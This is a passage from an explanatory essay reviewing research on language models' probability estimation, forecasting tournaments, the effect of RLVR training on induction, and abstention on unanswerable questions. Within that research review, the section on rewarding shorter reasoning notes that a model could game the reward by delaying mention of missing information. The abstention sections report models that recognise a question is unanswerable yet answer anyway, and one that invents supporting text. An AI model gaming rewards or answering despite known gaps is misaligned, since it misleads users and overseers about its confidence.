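In conversation, evidence usually arrives a piece at a time. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh et al., 2026) tested how seven open models changed their beliefs after each piece. The simplest test used a biased coin. After each of 100 flips, the researchers asked the model to predict the next one and took the probability it gave to the answer "heads" as its estimate of the coin's bias. With a uniform prior, the correct estimate is (heads + 1)/(flips + 2), the formula that gave 4/6 for our tennis player.

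The models' estimates usually moved in the right direction. Small models' estimates moved too little and stayed near one half. Larger models' estimates often moved too far, towards 0 or 1, even when the coin landed heads only 75% of the time.

Samanta and colleagues interpret this as overconfidence, but the models' answers could have another explanation. A right-or-wrong reward encourages a model to always predict the likelier result. Such a model would give "heads" a probability near 1 even if it believed the coin only slightly favored heads. To distinguish this from overconfidence, the researchers would have to ask the models to estimate the coin's bias.

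The same doubt affects a second test, with film ratings. The model saw 50 ratings from one user, worked out which of four types of user this was, and predicted the user's rating of another film. Samanta and colleagues measured how much of the model's probability was in the wrong place compared with the Bayesian answer. For the type of user, the figure improved from 61% in the 3-billion-parameter Llama model to 45% in the 70-billion one. For the predicted rating it got worse, from 28% to 53%. Larger models understood the user better and gave a worse distribution, which is what we'd see if they were putting nearly all their probability on the likeliest rating. (Some gap was unavoidable, because the models saw only each type's average ratings while the Bayesian calculation used the full distributions.)

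Medical triage gives clearer evidence that models can fail to use what they infer. A simulated patient described symptoms over several turns, sometimes exaggerating or playing them down, and the model had to judge how urgent the case was. The strongest models came to give the patient's true reporting style a probability of about 0.80, but they often failed to take it into account. Several models judged urgency more accurately when the prompt stated the style they had inferred.

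Even when patients described their symptoms accurately, models pushed the middle cases towards the extremes. They called between 54% and 95% of the "urgent" cases emergencies. Larger models also pushed cases that needed observation down to "routine", so caution alone can't explain the pattern.

The format of the conversation also affected the models' judgments. For five of the seven models, talking with the accurate patient lowered the probability of the correct urgency level by 5 to 17 percentage points compared with passively reading the same facts. In another test, models judged who was at fault in disputes from a Reddit forum, and were more inclined to side with the poster when chatting with a simulated version of them. A Bayesian would not have changed their verdict, because the facts were the same.

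All seven models come from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, which are about two years old, and none is a reasoning model. Reasoning helped Gemma 4 in the protein worlds, so we can't assume that current models make the same mistakes.

### The forecasting record

The best evidence that AI systems can form good beliefs comes from forecasting tournaments, where nobody knows the answer in advance. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the best AI systems, or bots. In spring 2026, the two teams answered 99 questions on subjects such as how many cars Tesla would deliver. The bots couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. Each team's forecast is roughly the median of its members' probabilities or, for numerical questions, an average of their distributions.

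On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's head-to-head score is 100 × ln(*b*/*p*), where *b* and *p* are the probabilities that the bot team and the professional team gave to the actual outcome. If the bots gave it 57% and the professionals 70%, the bots score about −20. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' average score for each season.

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
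|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A gap of 0.26 is equivalent to the bots giving 69.8% where the professionals gave 70%. If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time. The professionals may still have had a modest lead, since the range of plausible values in spring ran from −4.87 to 2.37, but even −4.87 is far from −20.

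Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in summer, down from nine in spring. The professionals outscored the bots on 64% of the spring questions, and the match was close only because the bots' wins tended to be by larger margins.

AI has done even better in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and machines. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that in spring 2026 people took the top two places and an AI came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on August 20, partway through the summer Cup, a bot called laertes led with 661 points to the best human's 621, and AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions.

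A Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck plays a large part. A high rank can also owe a lot to answering most of the questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that one simple bot came 33rd against 1,130 people in the spring Cup. It also came 33rd among the 54 who answered more than three-quarters of the questions, so everyone who beat it was in that group, and most of the people it beat had answered far fewer questions.

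ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI forecasts with those of superforecasters, is more disputed. The title of the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) states its conclusion. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that language models haven't equalled superforecasters in its work for clients, though it admits that the sample is small. It also cites Metaculus as showing that professionals lead by a large margin, which was true in 2025 but not in 2026.

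A more serious objection is that forecasters see the market price on ForecastBench questions that come from prediction markets. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 forecasters did worse than if they had copied the price. None of them reliably beat it, and neither did the superforecasters' median. A good score on these questions might show little more than a willingness to trust the market. The objection doesn't undermine the Metaculus comparison in the same way, because both teams could look up whatever markets existed.

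### Why forecasting systems do better than the models inside them

The laboratory and tournament results conflict less when we compare models from the same period. OpenEstimate's newest models, o4-mini and Qwen3-235B, came out in the second quarter of 2025, when the tournament bots were 20 points behind the professionals. Both kinds of evidence indicate that AI systems were mediocre at estimating probabilities then. Filbry and colleagues tested newer models, which did well once they could reason and run code.

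The rest of the difference probably comes from the software around the model. GreeneiBot2, which won the spring bot tournament, runs several searches in parallel before it forecasts. It collects news, uses two other companies' research tools, and takes screenshots of the web pages that will settle the question. The models in OpenEstimate had no search and could use only what they had learned in training.

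GreeneiBot2 also combines the results of several runs. Averaging removes some of the random error in single answers, as it does for human forecasters. It can also make Gemini's odds on a Taiwan blockade consistent. Gemini gave a 35% chance of a blockade and an 88% chance of no blockade, and the second figure implies a 12% chance of a blockade. The average of 35% and 12% is 23.5%, which leaves 76.5% for no blockade, and nobody can make a Dutch book against that pair. We don't know whether 23.5% is a good estimate, but a system that routinely averaged its answers this way would never show the inconsistency that Filbry and colleagues found.

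Combining forecasts from different bots helps up to a point. In spring, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten scored around −2. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, because including the weak bots made its forecasts worse than those of the strong bots alone.

Some systems then adjust the resulting forecast. They may cap it so that it never reaches 0% or 100%, or move it away from 50% in case averaging has left it too close to 50%. The prompt can also correct a known bias in advance. In the prompt for its own simple bots, Metaculus tells the model to describe what will happen if nothing changes, and reminds it that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo. Most human forecasters in the US intelligence tournament gave the status quo too little weight.

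How much each of these features contributes is less clear. Metaculus' *What AI forecasting strategy works best* compared the features of 42 bots with their scores in spring 2026. None of the 33 features tested had a statistically significant link to scores after correcting for multiple comparisons. Bots that scraped web pages or checked similar questions and markets tended to do better, while those that aggregated several forecasts or pushed their predictions away from 50% did slightly worse. The bots were few and differed in many ways, so this doesn't show that aggregation is useless, but it should make us wary of confident claims about which features make a bot forecast well.

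The best evidence that the surrounding software matters comes from Metaculus's simple bots, most of which give one prompt and a news summary to a single model. One of them won the tournament in early 2025. In spring 2026, for the first time, none made the top ten, and only one made the top twenty. More elaborate bots had overtaken them, although some may also have used stronger models.

Search is also the main way the tournaments differ from the problem of sparse evidence. A bot can look up Tesla's past deliveries, analysts' estimates and this week's news, so its evidence is no longer sparse, but there is nothing to look up about the tennis club's newest member. A forecasting system could still run the model many times and average the answers, but averaging wouldn't correct an error that all the runs share, such as the tendency to guess too high that Renda and colleagues found in every model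 they tested.

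## Does training on verifiable tasks cause the gap?

RLVR could harm induction, help it less than it helps deduction, or have little to do with why it is weak. Testing the same model before and after RLVR would show which.

Suppose a model solves 50% of inductive tasks and 50% of deductive tasks before RLVR, and 80% of the deductive ones afterwards. If it now solves 40% of the inductive tasks, RLVR made it worse at induction. If it solves 60%, RLVR improved its induction, but less than its deduction. If it still solves 50%, the weakness has another cause. To show that the choice of tasks is responsible, we also need to train a second copy of the model with the same amount of RLVR but more inductive tasks. If that copy ends up no better at induction than the first, a different mix of tasks wouldn't have helped.

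Even then, the first stage of training, called pre-training, could confound the results. A model may respond differently to training on a kind of puzzle it already saw many times in pre-training, and for most models nobody outside the developer can check what it saw.

### A small world with known training data

In *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) controlled both stages of training. They wrote a program that generates stories in which people give, sell, lend, break and repair objects, mixed with facts about who is related to whom. They trained a 107-million-parameter model from scratch on 3.2 million of these stories, then trained it further with GRPO on 220,000 tasks from four families.

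| Family | Typical task | Tasks in RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Deductive | After all these events, who has the ivory chess piece? | 140,000 |
| Abductive | Something is missing from this story. What is it? | 60,000 |
| Inductive | In two examples, the sister of someone's mother's father is called a great-aunt. What is Bonnie to Antonio? | 10,000 |
| Analogy | Agnes is to Andrea as Edward is to whom? | 10,000 |

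The stories varied in depth (from 1 to 10 events affecting the object in question) and in complexity (six levels of distracting material), giving 60 conditions. Pre-training covered only the eight easiest. The researchers ran 15 versions of RLVR, each with tasks from a different set of conditions, to compare a model's gains inside and outside the conditions used in its RLVR training.

The main measure is the ceiling gain, which is the share of problems the model solves at least once in 128 attempts minus the pre-trained model's share. A second measure does the same with a single attempt. On one group of deductive tasks, for example, the single-attempt score rose 16 points, from 42% to 58%, and the ceiling rose 15 points, from 64% to 79%.

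Gains in deduction, induction and analogy all carried over to conditions outside the RLVR data, where they were about 50–70% as large as inside. For abduction, however, Zhu and colleagues tested ten versions of the model outside the conditions used in RLVR, and the abductive ceiling was significantly lower than before RLVR in six and significantly higher in none. Five of the drops were small, between 0.7 and 4.8 points. The sixth was 17.9 points, in a version trained on every condition except the eight from pre-training.

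This is evidence of harm, since abduction is inductive in the broad sense. But RLVR didn't simply harm the skills that got the least practice, because abduction got six times as many tasks as rule induction, and rule induction improved.

The reward may matter more. In the main experiments, a wrong answer earned nothing, a correct answer earned 0.2, and correct written steps earned another 0.8. When the researchers rewarded only the answer, as RLVR usually does, the single-attempt abductive score fell below the pre-trained model's in both versions they tried. Giving the steps a weight of just 0.2 undid this drop.

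The inductive result is reassuring only about a simple kind of induction. Each task had one right answer. The model had to recognise a chain of relations and name it, and all 19 possible names had already appeared in pre-training. It never had to choose between two rules that both fitted or rate its confidence, so the experiment doesn't test belief estimation. Every version included the same 10,000 inductive tasks, so we can't tell what would have happened with none, which is closer to training on mathematics alone, or with 100,000. The researchers ran each version only once, so differences of a few points could be chance.

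Model size doesn't seem to explain the pattern. When the researchers repeated one version with models from 51 million to 1.02 billion parameters, single-attempt scores rose from 76% to 88% on induction and from 21% to 34% on abduction, which stayed the weakest family at every size.

### Two models with a common ancestor

Zhu and colleagues also gave their test to 18 released models, with three worked examples in each prompt. Here are some of the scores.

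| Model | Deductive | Inductive | Abductive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 83% | 75% | 26% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83% | 74% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 43% | 60% | 9% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 59% | 27% | 8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 65% | 53% | 9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 21% | 27% | 18% |

The third and fourth rows look like what the hypothesis predicts. Both models come from Qwen2.5-32B, but QwQ is a reasoning model and the other is an ordinary chat model. QwQ scores 16 points higher on deduction and 33 points lower on induction.

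Taken at face value, the scores suggest that training on verifiable tasks does harm, but it is doubtful that they mean what they seem to mean. The test counts a solution as correct only if a program can match its written steps to the expected ones, so a model that finds the right relation but writes out its reasoning differently scores zero. The last two rows suggest that something like this happened, because they show closely related models, released in the same month, and one gets three times as many deductive tasks right as the other. The two 32B models also went through different training after their common starting point, and RLVR is only one possible difference.

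### What practice at mathematics does elsewhere

Most developers don't train on stories about chess pieces, so the effect of RLVR on mathematics alone also matters. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) used RLVR on mathematics problems to train a copy of Qwen3-14B-Base, a full-sized open model that had only been through pre-training. They trained other copies to imitate a stronger model's solutions to the same problems. After RLVR, the average score rose from 30 to 51 on four tests of other reasoning (science, coding, planning and medicine) and from 46 to 53 on four tests that need little reasoning. On the tests that need little reasoning, the imitating copies fell to 29 or lower.

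More than half of the rise from 30 to 51 comes from one planning test, ACPBench, where the score went from 10.7 to 65.4. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, later tested the same base model and got 54.3 before any RLVR and 66.1 after it. The 10.7 probably reflects how the base model was prompted or marked more than how well it could plan. Huan and colleagues summarise transfer by dividing the average proportional gain on the other tests by the gain on mathematics, which gives about 80%. With a starting score of 54.3 on ACPBench, it would be about 14%.

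The newer experiment also used a second model, Gemma-3-12B-IT, and the same mathematics problems affected the two quite differently.

| Test | Qwen, before and after | Gemma, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 75.5 → 87.4 | 80.9 → 82.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 50.0 → 63.5 | 76.5 → 68.1 |
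| Use of tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |

None of the tests in either experiment is clearly inductive. The closest is MC-TACO, which includes questions about how long events usually take. Qwen gained 13.5 points on it and Gemma lost 8.4, so a study of only one model could have reached opposite conclusions depending on which model it used.

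Cheng and colleagues explain the mixture with a theory about strategies. In an idealised version, RLVR keeps only the strategies that the training problems favour most, in their original proportions to one another. Suppose a model calculates on 50% of its attempts at a puzzle, compares rival rules on 30% and guesses on the other 20%. If training favours only calculating, the model will always calculate, and its success rate on a puzzle that can be solved only by comparing rules will fall from 30% to zero. If training favours both calculating and comparing, the share of attempts that compare rules will rise from 30% to 37.5% (0.3/0.8).

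On this theory, mathematics training harms induction when it displaces the strategies that induction needs, and helps when both use the same strategies. That would fit Jin and colleagues' finding that models did arithmetic on card suits in failed attempts at rule induction. The researchers did find that Qwen used fewer different strategies after training, an average of 2.7 per question, down from 3.2 over the same number of attempts. But they measured this on mathematics, coding and science questions, so applying it to induction is a guess.

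### New abilities or sharper ones

Researchers have long disagreed about whether RLVR gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. They usually test this by allowing many attempts at each problem. If the original model can solve a problem once in a thousand tries and the trained model solves it every time, training has made an existing ability more reliable.

Results are mixed on whether RLVR enables a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, Cheng and colleagues found that RLVR raised Qwen's single-attempt score from 16% to 33%. With 1,024 attempts, however, the original model solved 27 problems and the trained model solved 25. On BoxNet, a puzzle that the original model rarely solved, RLVR raised the score with 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026)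 examined 29 school mathematics problems that a model got right only after RLVR, and found that the original model solved all of them within 64 attempts. According to *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), other researchers recovered much of the gain without training by starting the model's answer with a cue such as "Alright". However, *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR can combine steps a model already knows into chains of reasoning that it couldn't produce before.

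If RLVR mostly sharpens, then the limits on a model's induction come largely from pre-training. Mathematics practice might make inductive strategies rarer without erasing them, and a better prompt or a little practice could bring them back. (The reasoning models in the chess and card games did improve a good deal with a better prompt.)

In the controlled stories, RLVR's effect on induction does look like sharpening. The RLVR-trained models were well ahead of the pre-trained model with one attempt, but the pre-trained model nearly caught up when given 128 attempts. On deduction, it stayed behind however many attempts it had. This is the most direct support for the claim that RLVR helps induction less than deduction, but it is weak because deduction had 14 times as many training tasks and induction scores were already high enough to leave less room for improvement.

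This dispute matters little for belief estimation. A model that answers A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time will almost certainly give the right answer at least once in 128 attempts if either is right, whether or not 70% was a sensible probability for A. Sharpening would only make the model's uncertainty harder to see.

### Changing what the model practises

A better way to test whether training on mathematics and code causes the gap is to train copies of one model on different tasks. *GlyphBench* (2026) trained one copy of Qwen3.5-4B on simple games drawn in text, another on 100 mathematics problems, and a third on 100 coding problems. It then tested all three on Reasoning Gym, a collection of puzzles that none of them had trained on.

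At the highest token limit, the copy trained on games beat the original model on unfamiliar puzzles by 7.4 percentage points, the copy trained on mathematics by about 6.3, and the copy trained on code by about 2.9. Mathematics training therefore helped nearly as much as games training, and at lower limits it helped more. The games copy did best on the collection's ARC puzzles, which test rule induction. In a separate test with half the tokens, it scored 53% on ARC, against 38% for the original model.

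Some of this gain may have little to do with reasoning. The copy trained on games wrote shorter answers, so it ran out of tokens on only 7% of its attempts, compared with 23% for the original model. All three kinds of training reduced these failures. The paper reports one training run for each kind, so the gap of about one point between games and mathematics could easily disappear if the training were repeated.

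Other experiments find less transfer. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), practice in any of four domains raised a small model's mathematics score by about 20 points, but its skill at logic and puzzles improved mainly with practice at logic and puzzles. Logic is deductive, so limited transfer may be a general feature of RLVR rather than a problem specific to induction. If so, any skill that developers leave out of training would lag.

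Training on rule induction itself seems to help. In *Beyond 'Aha!'*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used RLVR to train separate copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on deduction, induction and abduction. The inductive task was to fill in a missing item in a sequence, which a program can check. The induction copy's average score on mathematics, coding and science tests rose from 35.3 to 37.0, slightly above the deduction copy's 36.7. With a 32-billion-parameter model, the deduction copy did better, averaging 48.1 to the induction copy's 46.9.

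In *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models*, Cao, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of deductive practice on induction more directly, but without RLVR. They trained student models to imitate written solutions from a stronger teacher model. Practice at logic puzzles alone improved the prediction of number sequences in only nine of 16 combinations of student, teacher and training method. Many of the failures probably came from a poor teacher model. One student, Qwen3-8B, got worse in 43 of 48 comparisons when it imitated Llama-3.3-70B, regardless of the tasks it practised.

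### Other explanations for weak induction

Pre-training is the strongest alternative explanation for the gap. If RLVR were the main cause, models without it should be better at induction, and often they aren't. GPT-4o failed nearly all of the hard train puzzles, and its estimates in OpenEstimate scored worse than those of o4-mini, a reasoning model. *Select and Improve* (2026) also supports this explanation. In its experiments with a special kind of arithmetic, RLVR selected and improved strategies from earlier training but never produced a new one. The paper concludes that developers should pay attention to the variety of the earlier training data as well as to RLVR. If that data contains few careful comparisons of competing explanations, RLVR may have little to select.

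Writing out a chain of reasoning might also hurt induction, regardless of how the model was trained. Jin and colleagues attributed some of the errors in their games to long chains, but Gemma 4 needed its reasoning to update beliefs accurately, and GPT-6 Astra scored higher on ARC-AGI-3 when it reasoned more. To separate the two effects, researchers could test one model with and without a written chain, both before and after RLVR. If scores are lower with the chain in both cases, the training isn't the cause.

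The best possible score can also be lower on inductive tasks than on deductive ones. If the evidence supports A with probability 0.7, no reasoner can be right more than 70% of the time on such questions. Suppose RLVR takes a model from 60% to 70% on these and from 60% to 95% on deductive tasks. The inductive gain looks much smaller, but the model has made all the possible improvement on induction, compared with 35 of a possible 40 points on deduction. The Brier score is limited too, since even someone who always states the correct probability can't average better than 0.21 on these questions.

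This could affect the abductive results in the controlled stories. Suppose the missing event moved the chess piece from Charity to Esther. A gift and a sale both change the owner and the holder in the same way, so the rest of the story may not reveal which it was. The checker accepts equivalent descriptions of the missing event, but if it doesn't count a sale as equivalent to a gift, models have to guess on some of these tasks. That might partly explain why even GPT-5.4 gets only 27%. It wouldn't explain why RLVR made some scores fall, since the tasks were equally ambiguous before and after.

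### Which experiments can identify a cause

The table ranks the designs by how well they can isolate the effect of training, from strongest to weakest.

| Design | Examples | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Control both pre-training and RLVR data | Zhu and colleagues | The share of inductive tasks never changed |
| Train copies of one model differently | *GlyphBench*, Hu and colleagues | Unknown pre-training, few repeated runs |
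| Test one model before and after RLVR | Cheng and colleagues, Huan and colleagues | Whether other tasks would have helped more |
| Compare released models with a shared ancestor | QwQ and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Every other difference in their training |
| Compare unrelated models | Jin and colleagues' four games | Size, data and almost everything else |

Helff and colleagues' paired runs on puzzles about trains belong in the second row, but both copies of the model practised the same puzzles, so comparing them can't show what practising mathematics does.

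The most dramatic evidence of harm to rule induction comes from the bottom two rows. In the rows above, rule induction usually improves after RLVR, and the clearest harm is to abduction outside the practised conditions. So RLVR is unlikely to make models generally worse at finding rules. It may well help them less than it would if the training mixture had more inductive tasks, but that results from developers' choice of tasks, and the same applies to other neglected skills.

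The question is still open for belief estimation, because none of these experiments asked a model for a probability. Researchers could adapt the set-up with invented stories to do so. They would give copies of the same pre-trained model equal amounts of RLVR, vary the share of inductive tasks from zero to half across the copies, and include stories that leave two or three explanations possible. The program that writes the stories could also calculate how likely each explanation is, and the researchers could compare those figures with the probabilities each copy states before and after training.

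## Do reasoning models recognise when evidence is insufficient?

Before a model can judge how strongly the evidence supports each answer, it has to recognise that more than one answer is still possible. This basic step in induction is easier to test than the rest. An evaluator can delete a fact needed to answer an ordinary question and see whether the model answers anyway. The evaluator knows the fact is missing, so the response can be checked against a known correct answer, unlike an estimate of the tennis player's chances.

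*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim et al., 2025) gives the example of a dog owner whose vet has prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, and who asks how much to give the dog. A bad reply is "Give her 50 mg", which is right for a 10 kg dog but five times too much for a 2 kg one. A good reply explains that the dose depends on the dog's weight, gives the rule, and asks what she weighs. This counts as abstention, although it is more useful than just "I don't know".

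A model that replies "50 mg" may have failed to notice that the weight is missing, which is a weakness in induction, or may have noticed and answered anyway, which is an unwillingness to say "I don't know". The reply is the same in both cases, so marking only the replies can't show which one occurred.

### AbstentionBench

AbstentionBench contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some leave out necessary information, like the one about the dog. Others rest on a false premise (when did George Orwell write *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*?), have no known answer (which country will host the 2050 Olympics?), depend on opinion or recent events, or leave it unclear what the user wants. Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models, mostly from 2024, and used a small language model to classify whether each reply counted as abstention. Its labels matched human labels 88% of the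 time.

The researchers told one small model, OLMo 7B, only that a college counsellor was advising Betty and James, and asked which of them wanted to major in a science or technology subject. The model chose Betty and quoted as evidence a sentence about her interest in computer science that wasn't in the text.

Larger models were hardly any better at abstaining. Llama 3.1 abstained on 66% of the unanswerable questions with 8 billion parameters, 64% with 70 billion and 68% with 405 billion. Reasoning models were much worse than the models they were tuned from:

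| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill, tuned from it | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1, tuned from it | 80% | 43% |

The reasoning models' abstention rate was 24 percentage points lower on average, a drop of about a third. They also abstained less on mathematics and science questions, the subjects they had been trained on most.

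However, neither of these reasoning models was trained with RLVR. Both learned to imitate written chains of reasoning, which for DeepSeek R1 Distill came from a larger model trained with reinforcement learning. The table therefore shows the effect of learning to reason in this style. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model presumably trained with reinforcement learning, abstained 66% of the time, about as often as most of the ordinary models.

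The Tulu 3 models allow a more direct test of RLVR because their developers released a copy after each stage of training. The table gives the abstention rates.

| Stage | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 44% | 49% |
| After imitating example answers | 43% | 57% |
| After learning from preferences between answers | 53% | 67% |
| After RLVR | 51% | 66% |

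RLVR lowered abstention by only one or two points, far less than 24. The direction fits the hypothesis, and a longer run might have lowered abstention further. On questions with missing context, the sharpest drop came before RLVR, when the models learned to imitate example answers. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the examples included few such questions.

Letting a model reason for longer didn't reliably help either. The researchers capped s1.1's reasoning at between 512 and 4,096 tokens. With higher caps it was more accurate, but it abstained about as often on one set of mathematics problems and less often on another. On graduate-level science questions with the context removed, o1 abstained 63% of the time at low reasoning effort, 78% at medium and 60% at high. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested newer models on instructions for robots and found that GPT-5.4 abstained less as its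 reasoning effort rose. One possible reason is that longer reasoning gives a model more chances to find an assumption that lets it answer.

### Doubts that don't reach the answer

One AbstentionBench question asks how fast the top of a ladder is sliding down when it is 3 metres above the ground, and offers four speeds. The researchers had deleted everything else. Early in its chain of reasoning, s1.1 noticed that the ladder's length was missing. It then tried several lengths to see whether any would produce one of the four speeds, and remarked that it was going in circles. It finally answered 6√2 metres per second without mentioning the missing length. (The question had no "can't tell" option, and a student in an exam might well have guessed too.)

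Kirichenko and colleagues found that the reasoning chains often expressed more doubt than the final answers. They also tested a system prompt, which is a set of instructions the model reads before the user's question. When the prompt told models to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient, both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more, without refusing many more answerable questions. The researchers doubt that a prompt can fix an inability to reason about uncertainty. But an instruction can't give a model a skill it lacks, so the improvement suggests that in at least some cases the models could already recognise that the evidence was insufficient but answered anyway.

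*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested five reasoning models on unanswerable mathematics problems. The prompt told the models to say "I don't know" if information was missing, but they did so only 17% to 54% of the time. In some failures, the model made up the missing information, such as a $9.99 handling charge. In others, it was still reasoning when it reached the 10,000-token limit.

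The researchers interrupted the failed chains at many points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the chains that had run out of tokens, the model correctly said "I don't know" at least once, though a long chain gives it many chances to do so. They also trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from the model's internal activity whether a question was answerable. By the end of the chain, the probe was right more than 80% of the time for most models. This shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Using the probe to decide when to nudge the model towards abstaining raised the weakest model's abstention rate from 17% to 61% and lowered its accuracy on answerable problems by only one point.

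*AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) provides more convincing evidence that willingness to abstain is the main obstacle for some models. A two-sentence instruction to abstain from unanswerable questions made Qwen3-4B abstain more often. Li and Gu then trained the model for ten steps to behave the same way without the instruction, using a single problem about the price of a payphone call with the opening rate left out. They never told the model that the problem was unanswerable.

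Its abstention rate on 404 unanswerable questions rose from 47% to 86%, with improvements in mathematics, history and graduate-level science. Training on the same payphone problem with the missing rate restored had no such effect. One problem about phone charges can't teach a model to find gaps in biology questions, so it must have been able to find many of them already. (The model also became a little too cautious, and its score on answerable questions fell from 91% to 87%.)

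The chains of reasoning support this conclusion. Before the training, Qwen3-4B wrote in nearly four-fifths of the unanswerable cases that something was missing, but it answered 42.7% of those cases anyway. After the training, that share fell to 4.5%.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, measured how often two other models noticed missing information and how often they abstained, after using GRPO to train them on questions with missing premises. From these figures we can estimate how many of the failures come from not noticing the gap:

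| Model | Abstains | Notices but answers | Doesn't notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before extra training | 47% | About 33% | About 20% |
| Qwen3-30B, after GRPO | 64% | 14% | 22% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, after GRPO | 53% | 12% | 35% |

(The estimates assume that a model always notices the gap when it abstains, and the first row uses different questions from the other two.)

Before the extra training, most of Qwen3-4B's failures were answers to questions it had recognised as unanswerable. After GRPO, most of the other two models' remaining failures came from not recognising that a question was unanswerable. Those two models' abstention rates had been only 21% and 19% before GRPO, so reinforcement learning can evidently teach a model to abstain if the training questions call for it. Gu and colleagues then trained the models to write down whether a question was answerable before trying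 to solve it, and to stop if it wasn't, which nearly eliminated the cases in the middle column.

### Rewarding shorter reasoning

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared seven reasoning models with ordinary instruction-tuned chat models from the same families. The ordinary models did better on questions they should refuse than on questions they should answer, and the reasoning models did the reverse. This matches the AbstentionBench result across a wider range of models, though the ordinary models' advantage on unanswerable questions came from four of the six pairs.

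All the reasoning models also abstained less reliably than the 83 people in an online study. The people had an easier task, since they saw examples of both kinds of question and then chose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable".

The reasoning models typically identified the missing information within the first quarter of the chain, then carried on. Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore designed a reward that penalises whatever comes after that point:

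reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × correct − 0.5 × (*n* − *k*)/*n*

Here *correct* is 1 for a right answer or a justified abstention and 0 otherwise, *n* is the number of sentences in the chain, and *k* is the first sentence that mentions missing information. A chain that first mentions the gap in sentence 10 and ends in a justified abstention scores 0.92 if it stops at sentence 12 and 0.63 if it continues to sentence 40. If it continues to sentence 40 and then answers instead of abstaining, it scores 0.13. A model could raise its score just by delaying any mention of the gap, but in practice the chains got shorter and the gap came up at about the same point or earlier.

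After training with this reward, four small models abstained more often on unanswerable questions, by an average of 17.5 percentage points (the abstract gives the gain as 14.7%). Their reasoning chains became 44% shorter, and their accuracy on answerable questions fell by about 3 points.

The shorter reasoning probably doesn't explain most of the improvement. When the researchers trained the models with a reward for correctness alone, abstention also improved, although the chains on unanswerable questions shortened only slightly, from an average of 1,261 tokens to 1,170. About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable, so under either reward the models got a lot of practice at abstaining and were rewarded for it. In ordinary RLVR, by contrast, a guess always has a higher expected reward than "I don't know", as Kalai and colleagues argued.

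### Gaps that are harder to notice

Most of these tests delete a necessary fact, which leaves an obvious gap, but real evidence often looks complete when it isn't. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) comes closer to that situation. It gave eight current models multiple-choice questions on Arctic science and allowed them to abstain. In one version of each question, a wrong option replaced the correct one, so every option was wrong.

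Every model abstained more often when no correct answer was available, but by only 5 percentage points on average. The largest increase was 11 points, for ChatGPT Astra. Differences between models were much larger. With the correct answer available, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained, the Claude models abstained 36% to 48% of the time, and ChatGPT Astra abstained 63% of the time. Astra therefore abstains often, but whether a correct answer is available has only a modest effect on when it does.

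This looks like poor detection, which greater willingness wouldn't fix. But a model can only notice that the right answer is missing if it would have known that answer. Some of these questions may have been too obscure, in which case the test shows a lack of knowledge more than a weakness in judging evidence.

The robot instructions show a similar weakness without demanding specialist knowledge. When an instruction mentioned an object that wasn't in the picture, the six models in *The Yes-Man Syndrome* abstained 41% of the time. When it could refer to more than one object, they abstained only 2.6% of the time. An ambiguous instruction is the more inductive case, because the evidence supports several readings and the model has to see that none is clearly right. (Guessing isn't always a mistake, though. Someone who asks for "the cup" when there are three identical cups on the table probably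 doesn't mind which one arrives.)

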